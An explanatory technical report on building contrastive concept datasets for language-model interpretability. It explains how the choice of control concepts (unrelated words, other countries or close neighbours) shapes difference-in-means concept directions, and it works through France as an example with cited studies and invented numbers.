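# Contrastive concept datasets with control concepts listed by a language model

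## What a contrastive concept dataset is

A contrastive concept dataset is a collection of prompts that researchers use to study how a language model represents one concept. Some prompts contain that concept, called the target, and the rest contain other concepts, called controls. If the target is France, the controls might be Japan, Peru, Kenya and a few dozen other countries, each replacing France in an otherwise identical prompt. A researcher runs all the prompts through the model, records the intermediate numbers it computes, and compares the two groups. Any difference between the groups is a candidate for the model's representation of the target.

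Researchers often ask a language model to write the list of controls (the control set) instead of writing it themselves. The model that writes the list is called the generator, and the model whose internals the researcher analyses is called the subject model. They may be the same model.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads add information from other tokens to the vector, and a small network called an MLP then adds the result of a further computation. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, write the step from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$ as

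$$a'_{l-1} = a_{l-1} + \sum_{h} h(a_{l-1}), \qquad a_l = a'_{l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}(a'_{l-1})$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation, as the word is used from here on, is the vector at one layer for one token. In Gemma 3 27B, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) analyses, it has 5,376 entries.

Each layer adds to the total, so the 5,376 unlabeled numbers in an activation represent many things at once. At the end of "Tell me about France", the vector reflects the country, but also that the text is a request, that the sentence is complete, that this is the fourth or fifth token, and probably much that nobody has named.

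Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured part of this mixture. They ran thousands of text sequences through older models and split the activation at position $t$ of sequence $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all activations, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ minus $\mu$, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average activation over the sequence $c$ minus $\mu$, and the last term, $\mathrm{resid}$, is the remainder. On web text, the positional part of GPT-2's activations was 0.84 times the size of the activations themselves (after subtracting $\mu$, and averaged over layers). For Llama 2 the ratio was only 0.14, so the numbers don't carry over between models. But in both models, part of every activation depends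 on the token's position and not on what the text is about. The $\mathrm{ctx}$ vectors did cluster by topic, but there is no separate term for a concept such as France. Anything the model computes about France is mixed into $\mathrm{ctx}$ and $\mathrm{resid}$ with everything else specific to that text, and isolating it requires a comparison.

### The difference in means

The simplest comparison is a subtraction:

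$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} a_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{x \in K} a_l(x)$$

Here $T$ is the set of prompts about the target, $K$ is the set of prompts about the controls, and $|T|$ and $|K|$ are the numbers of prompts in each. $a_l(x)$ is the subject model's activation at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, at a token the researcher fixed in advance. The left-hand term is the average activation on the France prompts, the right-hand term is the average activation on the control prompts, and $v$ is the difference in means. This report calls $v$ the concept direction because it points from the controls towards the target.

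If every prompt begins with "Tell me about", the contribution of those words appears in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The cancellation would be exact only if the contributions of the different words added up. Attention and the MLP are nonlinear, so "Tell me about" and the country name interact, and some of the interaction stays in $v$. Researchers who use the method rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that high-level concepts correspond to roughly linear directions in a model's activations.

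The subtraction leaves every average difference between $T$ and $K$, including differences unrelated to France. For example, if "France" is a single token and most of the controls take three, $v$ will probably partly reflect that difference in token count.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prompted Claude models with "Tell me about" followed by a word, and read the activation at the colon after the label that opens the model's turn. That token is identical in every prompt, so the target and the controls cannot differ in which token is read. From each word's activation he subtracted the mean over 100 varied baseline words, including desks, gondolas, courage and rice. Because $K$ holds 100 prompts and $T$ only one, oddities of single control words mostly average out, while any oddity of the target prompt goes into $v$ at full weight.

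In another version, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the frame "Here is a word:", averages over the word's own tokens, subtracts the same average over 99 baseline words and scales the result to length one. The two methods may not give the same direction for the same word.

### Three uses of the direction

To detect the concept in new text, a researcher can take the dot product of $v$ with the activation at each token (or the cosine similarity, which ignores length) and treat a high value as a sign that the concept is present. The main alternative is a probe, a classifier that learns to predict from an activation which group its prompt came from. A linear probe learns one weight per entry of the activation, and those weights form a vector that can replace $v$. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts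 per task, and found difference in means among the best at detection.

Steering means adding the direction to the model's activations while it writes, $a_l \leftarrow a_l + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output turns to France, the direction influences what the model does, which detection alone can't establish. The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the length of $v$, so *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* measures the typical length of an activation at that layer and scales $v$ so that a strength of 1 adds a vector of that length. In AXBENCH, steering controlled the model less well than prompting for the concept, but this matters little when the aim is to find out what a direction does.

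The third use is to find which learned features respond to the target. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Nobody chooses these features beforehand, so people have to label them afterwards, as Wendlinger and colleagues point out. A contrastive dataset instead starts from a concept the researcher has picked. Researchers can use the two together to find which features are more active on France than on the controls. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that France shares features for European nationalities and for multilingual identity with Germany, Italy and Spain. Other features were tied to a single country, such as one for Japanese governance.

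It is less clear whether such features also make good tools. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in AXBENCH on either detection or steering, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports no clear advantage for them in comparable settings. Khanuja and colleagues report the opposite for culture. On Gemma 2 9B, judges found their steered text more culturally faithful than explicitly prompted text in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful in 24%. However, the tests differed. AXBENCH used one feature per concept, while Khanuja and colleagues combined many across all layers, and the prompt they compared against only stated which country the user was from.

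### From random images to paired prompts

The idea is older than today's language models. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) applied it to image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To study stripes, they collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. They could then measure how much a small step along this vector raised the network's score for "zebra".

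Two of their observations apply directly to control lists. First, a random set of images also yields a vector, so getting one doesn't show that the vector is meaningful. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and kept only concepts whose effect on the classifier was consistent. Second, related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, give vectors that point in similar directions. To make finer distinctions, they replaced the random pictures with rival concepts, such as dots and mesh for stripes. Contrasting France with other countries uses the same method, while contrasting it with a hundred assorted nouns is closer to the original version with random pictures.

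For language models, researchers began with contrasting prompts. Activation Addition subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on another, and Contrastive Activation Addition extended this to many pairs. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers and reported that larger datasets give better directions than a single pair.

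Wehner and colleagues also distinguish paired from unpaired inputs. In a paired dataset, each positive prompt has a negative partner made from the same example, while in an unpaired dataset the two groups come from unrelated examples. They prefer pairs when they are available, because pairs better separate the target from other factors that could differ between the groups. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) builds pairs from shared sentence templates. In one of its pairs for envy, the narrator scrolls through someone's flawless selfies in one sentence and admires her profile picture in the other, so the sentences differ in more than envy.

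Pairing helps because it forces whoever writes the prompts to hold the rest of the sentence fixed. It doesn't change the arithmetic, since with equal numbers of prompts on both sides, the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the two averages.

France fits this scheme awkwardly because a country, unlike honesty, has no opposite. "Tell me about France" and "Tell me about Japan" match in wording, but Japan is only one of nearly two hundred possible partners, and the difference depends on which one is chosen. Subtracting Japan from France leaves the concept of Europe in the result, while subtracting Belgium mostly removes it. The method needs a list of partners so that it can average over them and keep any one from dominating.

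### France against other countries

The closest published case is the study by Khanuja and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University. They took 22 countries, including France, and for each target subtracted the mean of all the others. For each country, their inputs were about a hundred statements about its culture from an existing collection and about a hundred more written by GPT-4.1. To check that the model's activations carried information about the country, they removed the country names from the statements and trained a linear probe to guess the country from Gemma 2 9B's activations. The probe scored 53.2% on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every country equally, where chance would give 4.5%. A perfect score was not possible because a statement such as "tea is popular" fits many countries.

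The running example in this report is simpler, with bare country names in a fixed frame and ordinary activations instead of the sparse-autoencoder features that Khanuja and colleagues subtracted.

Two other works show how much a direction depends on what the researcher subtracts. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) also computes one direction per country, but subtracts the mean of a set of Western "anchor" sentences, so its directions run from the West to the country in question. Lindsey's appendix lists 50 countries, including France, but he uses them as concepts to test and the hundred assorted nouns as his baseline. All three procedures yield what could be called a country direction, but there is no reason to expect them to agree, so a France direction has a definite meaning only together with its control set.

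### The decisions, in order

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists 14 settings that a user of these methods must choose, from how to construct the contrasting examples to the final intervention. For a dataset with a generated control set, the main decisions come in roughly the following order. The order matters because a good choice of layer cannot remove a difference that a badly chosen control set introduced.

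1. What the result has to show. A detector for France may work perfectly well on a direction that also contains "country" and "Europe". A claim about what the model represents about France in particular needs a stricter comparison.
2. What kind of controls to use: unrelated words, other countries, or close neighbours such as Belgium and Spain. This settles what the subtraction removes.
3. Where the list comes from, and how long it should be. A reference work, an existing dataset and a generator are all possible. Wehner and colleagues caution that text from a language model can bring in confounders through that model's biases and errors.
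4. Which entries to drop, and how to balance the rest. A generated list of countries may contain things that aren't countries, or too much of one continent.
5. Which prompts to put the names into. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) uses fixed frames when it compares different words, because natural sentences vary from word to word in ways that nobody can hold constant.
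6. Where to read the activation: at which layer, at which token, and whether from the residual stream or from the output of a single component.
7. How to turn the activations into a direction, by difference in means or with a probe, and whether to scale it to a standard length.
8. How to test it. At a minimum this means prompts that played no part in computing the direction, and a few placebo targets: controls such as Japan that go through the whole analysis as if they were France.

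## What subtracting same-category controls removes

Whether to compare France with unrelated words or with other countries depends on which parts of the France activation the controls also contain. A simple additive model makes this easy to work out. Suppose the activation on a prompt about concept $i$ is a sum of four vectors:

$$a_i = p + c_i + s_i + n_i$$

The prompt part $p$ comes from the frame, such as "Tell me about", and is the same in every prompt. All members of a category share the category component $c_i$, which for France and Japan stands for "country". The concept-specific part $s_i$ belongs to the concept alone. The nuisance part $n_i$ covers effects unrelated to meaning, such as how common the word is or how many tokens it takes.

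Write $F$ for France and a bar for an average over the controls. Against an unrelated baseline, the difference in means is

$$v = (c_F - \bar c) + (s_F - \bar s) + (n_F - \bar n)$$

Only $p$ cancels completely. The average $\bar c$ mixes the categories of desks, courage and rice, so it removes what all these words have in common (being English nouns, for example) and leaves nearly all of "country" in the result. If the controls are countries too, $\bar c$ equals $c_F$, and the first bracket disappears:

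$$v = (s_F - \bar s) + (n_F - \bar n)$$

The term $\bar s$ is contamination from the controls' specific parts, and it shrinks as the list grows. If France's and the controls' specific parts are all equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between $s_F - \bar s$ and $s_F$ is $1/\sqrt{1+1/m}$ for $m$ controls. The cosine is 0.71 with Japan as the only control, 0.89 with four countries and 0.98 with twenty. The nuisance term stays in both cases, unless the controls share France's nuisance part.

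### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a space has only three axes, which stand for "country", "Europe" and "France only", and France is at (4, 2, 1). This example uses invented numbers and assumes the axes are at right angles. Unrelated words average (0, 0, 0), European countries other than France average (4, 2, 0), and countries outside Europe average (4, 0, 0).

| Control set | Average of the controls | France minus the average | Cosine with the France-only axis |
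|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 1) | 0.22 |
| Countries, a quarter of them European | (4, 0.5, 0) | (0, 1.5, 1) | 0.55 |
| European countries only | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |

The first cosine is $1/\sqrt{4^2+2^2+1^2}$, and the other two follow in the same way. Each difference can also serve as a detector, which scores an activation by its dot product with the difference. With unrelated words as controls, France scores 21, Germany 20, Japan 16 and a desk 0, so the detector picks out countries well but barely distinguishes France from Germany. With mixed countries as controls, France scores 4, Germany 3 and Japan 0. With European controls, France scores 1 and everything else scores 0.

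If a fraction $f$ of the controls share a property with France, the subtraction removes a fraction $f$ of that property and leaves $1-f$. In the second row, a quarter of the controls are European, so 1.5 of France's 2 on the Europe axis remains. Properties that France lacks also enter the direction with a minus sign. If a fifth of the controls are landlocked, the France direction contains minus one fifth of the vector for "landlocked". The direction therefore depends on which countries are listed, even when every entry is correct. For example, a list that is half European would raise the cosine from 0.55 to 0.71.

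A drawback of stricter controls is that nuisance differences make up more of $v$. Suppose we add a fourth, nuisance axis where France has a value of 1, perhaps because its name is a single token, and all controls have 0. With unrelated words as controls, the nuisance difference accounts for 1/22 of the squared length of $v$, or about 5%. With European countries as controls, it accounts for half, and it lowers the cosine between $v$ and the France-only axis from 1 to 0.71. The nuisance difference is the same size in both cases, but the stricter controls remove most of the difference in meaning.

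### Whether being European is part of France

The 0.55 is a partial failure only if "European" doesn't belong to the concept France, and arguably it does. Someone who didn't know that France is in Europe would be missing something about France, and a model without that information would get many questions about France wrong. But Germany is also in Europe, so this information can't distinguish the two.

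We can't choose between these views by looking at the activation, because France is at (4, 2, 1) in both. They differ in which countries France is compared with. Being European distinguishes France from most countries, but not from other European ones.

French-speaking controls such as Belgium and Senegal would also remove some of the French language from the result. A control like "the French Republic" would remove nearly everything and leave a difference in wording. None of these choices isolates exactly what is France. "Concept-specific" therefore has no meaning until the controls are named. The concept-specific signal is whatever remains of the target's activation after removing everything it shares with those controls, and $s_F$ in the equations above is shorthand for "$s_F$ relative to this list".

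A formula in Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, makes the dependence explicit. They write a concept as a sum of steps down a hierarchy, each step being the difference between a child and its parent. For an image of a cat, the steps run from animal to mammal to cat. Applied to France, the sum is

$$a_{\text{France}} = a_{\text{country}} + (a_{\text{European}} - a_{\text{country}}) + (a_{\text{France}} - a_{\text{European}})$$

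where $a_{\text{European}}$ stands for European countries in general. All the intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true whatever the vectors are. Subtracting the average country removes the first term, and subtracting the average European country removes the first two. How far down the hierarchy the subtraction reaches is up to the person who picks the controls.

### Leaving the target out of the average

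One way to define the category component is as the average over all $k$ members of a list, with the target among them. The specific parts are then deviations from an average, so they sum to zero. The other $k-1$ specific parts must add up to $-s_F$, and their average is $-s_F/(k-1)$. Ignoring nuisance, the target minus the mean of the others is

$$s_F - \left(-\frac{s_F}{k-1}\right) = \frac{k}{k-1}\, s_F$$

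Taking France out of the average therefore changes only the vector's length, not its direction. With the 22 countries that Khanuja and colleagues used, the length is multiplied by 22/21, or about 1.05. With two countries, it doubles. A researcher who compares lengths across lists of very different sizes should correct for this factor.

This holds algebraically for any $k$ vectors, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that the list's members have anything in common.

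### Right angles between a category and its members

Subtraction cancels whatever is identical in the target and the controls, but the result can still contain some of the "country" component. If the model represents France as a more typical country than most, say with 4.4 on the country axis where the others average 4, then 0.4 remains after subtraction. Ideally, the result would be orthogonal to the category component, so that moving an activation along the France direction would make it neither more nor less country-like.

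Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect this. They look at the model's last step, where it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The score of token $y$, called its logit, is the dot product of the final activation with a vector $g(y)$ that belongs to the token, its unembedding. Now suppose that some vector $\ell$ represents "country", in the sense that adding it to the activation makes countries more likely as the next word without favouring any country over another. Adding $\ell$ changes the log odds of "France" against "Japan" by

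$$\ell \cdot \big(g(\text{France}) - g(\text{Japan})\big)$$

By assumption these odds must not change, so the product is zero. The same argument works for every pair of countries, so all countries have the same dot product with $\ell$. France minus the average of the other countries is therefore orthogonal to $\ell$. Park and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a parent concept's vector is orthogonal both to the difference between a child and the parent and to the difference between two children.

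The theorem implies that if a model has vectors that behave in this way, they are at right angles, but whether a model has them must be tested. Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B with WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of meanings. They found 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and projected other words onto it. For most categories, the held-out members landed near 1 and random words near 0, as the theory predicts.

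They also calculated the effect of adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to Gemma's final activation. On average, animal words gained 5.13 logits relative to plant words, while reptile words moved by only −0.06 relative to mammal words. But the second figure had a standard deviation of 1.22, so individual pairs of words did move. The separation holds on average, but a single target such as France could deviate from it.

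### Is a cosine near zero surprising?

Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and in a space that large almost any two random vectors are close to orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to the first version of Park and colleagues' paper. Its experiments gave much the same results for nonsense categories filled with random objects, and even for an untrained unembedding matrix. The critique attributed this partly to whitening, which rescales a set of vectors to have equal variance in every direction. Park and colleagues whiten the unembeddings before measuring angles, and whitening pushes vectors towards right angles.

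In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to new ones in the revised paper. With a randomly chosen category as the parent, the cosine was far from zero, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the result. A second baseline shuffled the word vectors, which destroys their meaning. The right angles survived this at first, because the parent's word list contains all of the child's words. Park and colleagues broke this overlap by drawing 70% of the words independently for each category, and then only the real vectors kept their right angles. I think this answers the critique well as far as orthogonality between parents and children is concerned.

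To check whether a France direction is free of "country", the category vector has to come from countries that played no part in the subtraction. If "country" is instead the average of the control list, the list members' differences from that average will have a mean dot product of exactly zero with it. This is true of any set of vectors, so it is not evidence that the subtraction removed "country".

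Two conditions limit the theorem's practical use. Without whitening, Park and colleagues found cosines that were not close to zero, so we can't assume the result holds for a plain difference in means on raw activations. The shared component still cancels, but the remainder may point partly towards or away from the category. The theorem also covers only the final layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an open question.

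### Measurements in other layers

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on those layers in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They studied 25 models that process images and 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families. Their concepts are categories from the image collection ImageNet-22K that also occur in a list of common words, with parents and siblings taken from WordNet. They averaged over each concept's members to get its vector, and whitened the vectors before comparing them. They measured each of three cosines twice, once with the parent as the reference and once with a random unrelated concept.

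| Reference | Child and reference | Child minus reference, and reference | Child minus reference, and sibling minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Unrelated concept | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |

The values for the parent are averages over layers and WordNet pairs, and the pattern held at every layer. Shang and colleagues don't say which of the 44 models these averages include. In a separate plot for four models, including Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, the middle cosine is also centred on zero.

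If we take the first row at face value and assume that the child's difference from its parent is orthogonal to the parent, the parent accounts for $0.72^2$, or 52%, of the child's squared length. The child's cosine with its own specific part is then 0.69. An unrelated baseline would therefore give a much higher cosine than the 0.22 in the invented example, but roughly half of the direction would still be category. These figures are averages over WordNet concepts in whitened space, and those for countries in raw activations could be quite different.

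The last column supports same-category controls less strongly than it appears to, because some of the effect is arithmetic. Two siblings have a cosine of 0.73 after subtracting an unrelated reference and −0.30 after subtracting their parent. But if three vectors have equal length and are all at right angles, subtracting the third from the other two gives differences with a cosine of 0.50, because both contain the same subtracted vector. A baseline averaged over a hundred varied words mostly avoids this, since such an average is short.

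We shouldn't expect a cosine of −0.30 for countries either. If a parent is the exact average of $k$ equally spaced children, the cosine between any two children's deviations from the parent is $-1/(k-1)$. That is −0.33 for four children and about −0.005 for the world's nearly two hundred countries.

### The same geometry from word co-occurrence

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) accept that the right angles are real but dispute what they mean. Park and colleagues derive the right angles from the requirement that a concept vector should change one concept and leave others alone. Nava and Wyart get approximately the same geometry from a much simpler source, how often words appear near each other in text.

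They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet co-occur more often, after correction for how common each word is. On average, this co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the distance $d$ between two words in the hierarchy:

$$f(d) = \alpha e^{-\beta d}$$

They then constructed vectors whose dot products follow this curve and contain no other information about meaning. When they ran Park and colleagues' test on these vectors, the differences between children and parents were close to orthogonal to the parents, but not exactly orthogonal even without noise. Shuffling the parents moved the cosines well away from zero. The unembeddings of Gemma 2B behaved similarly.

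The theory also predicts that if directions are ordered by how much the vectors vary along them, the first will separate broad branches of a hierarchy and later ones will separate finer branches. This held in both Gemma and word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. In a small hierarchy of organisms, plants split from animals before birds split from fish. If countries follow the same pattern, differences between regions are larger than differences between neighbours, and a France direction computed against the whole world will include a large component shared by European countries.

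The objection doesn't affect the subtraction, because whatever countries share cancels, whether they share it because the model has a notion of "country" or because their names turn up in similar texts. But it does undermine using the geometry to infer how the model works. A France direction at right angles to "country" is no evidence that the model has learned that France is a country, or that it uses this fact to answer questions. The plant and animal calculation doesn't provide that evidence either. At the last layer, the change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with a difference of unembeddings, so it restates the geometry and would be the same for any input text. Evidence that a model uses a direction has to come from interventions at earlier layers, whose effects pass through the rest of the network.

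The objection is limited because Nava and Wyart show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it causes the pattern in a large language model. Their theory applies directly only to word2vec-style embeddings, and they left out words with several meanings, whose meaning a language model has to work out from context.

### Where the additive model breaks down

A country belongs to many categories that don't form a single path down a tree. France, for example, is European, a republic, a nuclear power and a wine producer. WordNet gives some concepts more than one parent, and Park and colleagues used only one of them. Controls that match France on one category leave the others in the result, in proportion to how rare each is on the list. Location may also be continuous, as Nava and Wyart treat it. Spain and Poland would then be European to different degrees, and there would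 be no single "Europe" vector to subtract.

The model also has no term for the interaction between the frame and the concept. Same-category controls remove more of this interaction than unrelated words do, because the part that applies to countries in general occurs on both sides and cancels. The part specific to France remains, which is why a direction from one frame may not carry over to another.

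A more basic problem is that the equation has separate terms for $s_F$ and $n_F$, but the data contain only their sum. Famous countries have common names, so a part of $v$ that varies with word frequency could belong to either term. Averaging over more controls does not separate the terms unless some controls have names as common as France's.

A good fit doesn't validate the additive model either. Shang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy example in which the model is supposed to explain a grid of points by two concepts. They left the second concept out of the data, but the model still explained 99.1% of the variance because the first concept accounted for nearly all of it. After whitening, the figure dropped to 56.4%. Similarly, an additive model could fit the raw activations of two hundred countries very well by capturing "country" and "Europe", while capturing almost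 nothing about France.

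## Choosing between unrelated words, same-category concepts and close neighbours

A France direction can support several claims, and each needs its own control set. The kind of control also limits how many controls there are to average over. English has thousands of nouns unrelated to France, and the world has nearly two hundred countries, but only eight countries border France in Europe.

### Unrelated words, for a concept as a whole

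Researchers who study whether models can report on their own internal states mostly use unrelated words as the baseline. Lindsey computes a word's vector with the "Tell me about" recipe described earlier and adds it to the model's activations during a later conversation. He tells the model that someone may have injected a thought in this way and asks whether it notices one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In another experiment, he asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The model's activations while writing the sentence aligned with the "aquariums" vector, more strongly than when he told the model not to think about aquariums.

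Both experiments need a vector that represents the whole concept. A model that receives a bread vector passes by answering "bread", so the vector should contain food and baking as well as whatever distinguishes bread from cake. If the baseline consisted of other foods, failures would be harder to interpret, because the vector might contain too little of "food" for the model to name the right kind of thing. Unrelated words are also more practical, because one list of a hundred serves every concept in a study. Same-category controls require a new list for each category, and it isn't obvious what the list for "justice" would contain.

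A concept doesn't need a list of control concepts if it is a property that a text can lack. For "all caps", Lindsey subtracted the activations on a single control prompt from those on a text in capitals.

When the controls are unrelated words, a high score doesn't identify the concept very precisely. Activations that align with the aquariums vector might represent fish or zoos. This ambiguity does little to weaken Lindsey's conclusion that models can represent a word they are not writing, but showing that the model represented aquariums rather than fish would require including fish among the controls.

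### How much the resulting vectors share

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* follows Lindsey's recipe for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, with 100 common nouns as the baseline. The pairwise cosines of the resulting vectors average only 0.032, but their standard deviation is 0.281, about twenty times the 0.014 ($1/\sqrt{5376}$) expected for random directions in 5,376 dimensions. Many pairs are therefore further from orthogonal than we might expect if subtracting the baseline left only what is specific to each concept.

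Random directions in $d$ dimensions have a mean squared cosine of $1/d$. Here the mean squared cosine is $0.032^2 + 0.281^2 \approx 0.080$, which is what random directions would have in only 12 or 13 dimensions.

Leftover shared components are one possible cause. For example, "food" would remain in the vectors for both bread and cheese and raise their cosine. In the previous section's invented example, if each country also has a component of length 1 along its own axis, subtracting unrelated words leaves France and Germany with a cosine of 20/21, or 0.95. A component that all 500 vectors share in the same direction can't be the main cause, because it would raise the mean. The mean is 0.032, so such a component could account for only about 3% of the vectors' squared length. The shared components would have to be limited to groups of concepts or have opposite signs in different concepts.

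At least one large axis of this sort exists. The direction along which the 500 vectors vary most (their first principal component) holds 18.4% of the variance, which alone would spread the cosines by about 0.18. It nearly coincides with the direction that separates concepts the model often detects from those it rarely detects. One end of that direction promotes tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other promotes "confused" and "ambiguous". It also correlates with how easily the model can put a concept into words. This looks more like a general property of words than a category such as food. Word frequency or concreteness might be involved, but nobody has established which. Comparing cosines within and between categories would show how much of the spread comes from leftover categories.

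A concept's position along the separating direction affects how often the model detects it. The researchers divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They then gave each often-detected concept the position of a random rarely detected one along this direction and left the rest of its vector unchanged. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. The opposite swap raised detection of the other group from 8.8% to 34.2%. Swapping everything except the position along this direction changed detection by similar amounts.

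So if a model detects an injected France vector, part of the reason may be a property that France shares with hundreds of other words. This is a reason not to conclude anything about France in particular, though it doesn't undermine the claim that models sometimes detect injected concepts.

### Prompts without any concept

Controls can also omit the concept without replacing it. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a classifier on the activations at each layer and extract the direction to which its prediction is most sensitive. As few as 64 labelled prompts per concept were enough. The same researchers later searched for 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News describes as fears (of marriage, insects and buttons), kinds of expert, moods, a preference for places such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur, and personas such as Ada Lovelace.

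Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, reuse the 512 concepts and explain how the dataset works. Every prompt asks for the model's thoughts on a general statement, such as "Truth is objective." Half of the prompts begin with an instruction like "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage," and the other half, the negatives, have no such prefix. They used 400 statements, 200 for each half, so the halves also differ in their statements, though much of this difference should average out.

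The comparison does little to isolate the concept. The positive prompts contain an extra sentence, an instruction, a request to play a character and the idea of fear, and all of these can enter the direction for "fear of marriage". The extra sentence also moves every later token to a different position. Davarmanesh and colleagues give this as a reason why a large difference between the two groups may not be about the concept.

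These negatives are still good enough for steering. With a better choice of tokens and training labels, Davarmanesh and colleagues successfully steered Llama 3.1 8B towards about 95% of the 512 concepts. Making a model behave like someone afraid of marriage requires the role and the fear as well as marriage, so it helps that the direction includes them. However, the 95% is not evidence of 512 separate representations. A test for those could use "Personify someone who is afraid of insects" as a negative for marriage. The benchmark already contains roughly a hundred fears that could serve as controls for each other.

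### Other members of the category, or just one

Testing a claim about France alone requires other countries as controls, because subtracting them removes what all countries share. Always subtracting one standard country, such as the United States, may seem simpler. Language researchers often use English this way.

Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, compared the two options directly. They ran 500 sentences, each in every language of the study, through Gemma 3 12B. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features and averaged these for each language. From the target language's average they subtracted the average for either all the other languages or English alone. Because the sentences have the same meaning in every language, the subtraction roughly cancels their subject matter. They kept the three features with the largest differences, positive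 or negative, turned them back into a vector, and added it to the model's activations just before it answered a multiple-choice question in the target language.

In a second variant, they made the same changes to the features of the question itself and added the whole edited representation. The table gives average percent accuracy across languages on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another in nine languages, and PAWS-X, which tests whether two sentences mean the same in five languages.

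| Task and signal added | No steering | Reference: all other languages | Reference: English |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, three features | 45.6 | 49.8 | 48.6 |
| PAWS-X, three features | 54.78 | 62.62 | 63.36 |
| XNLI, whole representation | 45.6 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| PAWS-X, whole representation | 54.78 | 67.93 | 67.72 |

When they added only the three features, English was also the better reference on a third task, XCOPA, which is about causes and effects. The choice of reference made little difference overall. The largest gap between references in the table is 1.2 points, on XNLI, where the 95% confidence interval for the gain over no steering runs from 1.7 to 6.4 points.

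This is good news for anyone who only wants to steer, but accuracy doesn't measure how specific a direction is. With English as the only reference, a feature that is active on English and inactive on Thai counts as a large difference. The same feature could also be inactive on Turkish and Vietnamese, and the "Thai" direction would then partly be a direction away from English. Such a direction might raise accuracy just as well. For claims about Thai specifically, the average of many languages is a safer reference, for the same reason that twenty countries are better than Japan alone.

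Averaging over the category leaves other problems. When Wang and Koehn rewrote Chinese and Japanese questions in the Latin alphabet, the selected features became less active, so they were probably responding partly to the writing system. Subtracting the average of the other languages could not remove the effect of Chinese characters, because most of those languages don't use them. Using Japanese as the main control for Chinese would have removed some of it, since Japanese shares many of the characters.

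### Close neighbours

Japanese would be a close neighbour of Chinese in this respect, because it shares more with Chinese than its category. For France, the obvious close neighbours are Belgium, Spain and Italy. They suit questions about fine distinctions, such as what separates France from the most similar countries in the model's activations. They are also the hardest test for a detector, since one that confuses France with Belgium is detecting something broader than France.

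Using close neighbours as controls subtracts everything they share with the target, including features a researcher may want to keep. For example, French is an official language in four of the eight countries that border France in Europe (Belgium, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Monaco). If the model represented "French-speaking" as a simple yes or no, using all eight as controls for France would remove half of that feature.

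It therefore helps to choose controls property by property, so that they share the properties the subtraction should remove and lack the ones it should keep. Someone who wants a France direction without "country" and "Europe", but with the French language, can use Germany, Italy, Poland and other European countries where French has no official role. To remove the language as well, they can add Belgium and Luxembourg, though two French-speaking countries in a list of twenty remove only a tenth of the language component.

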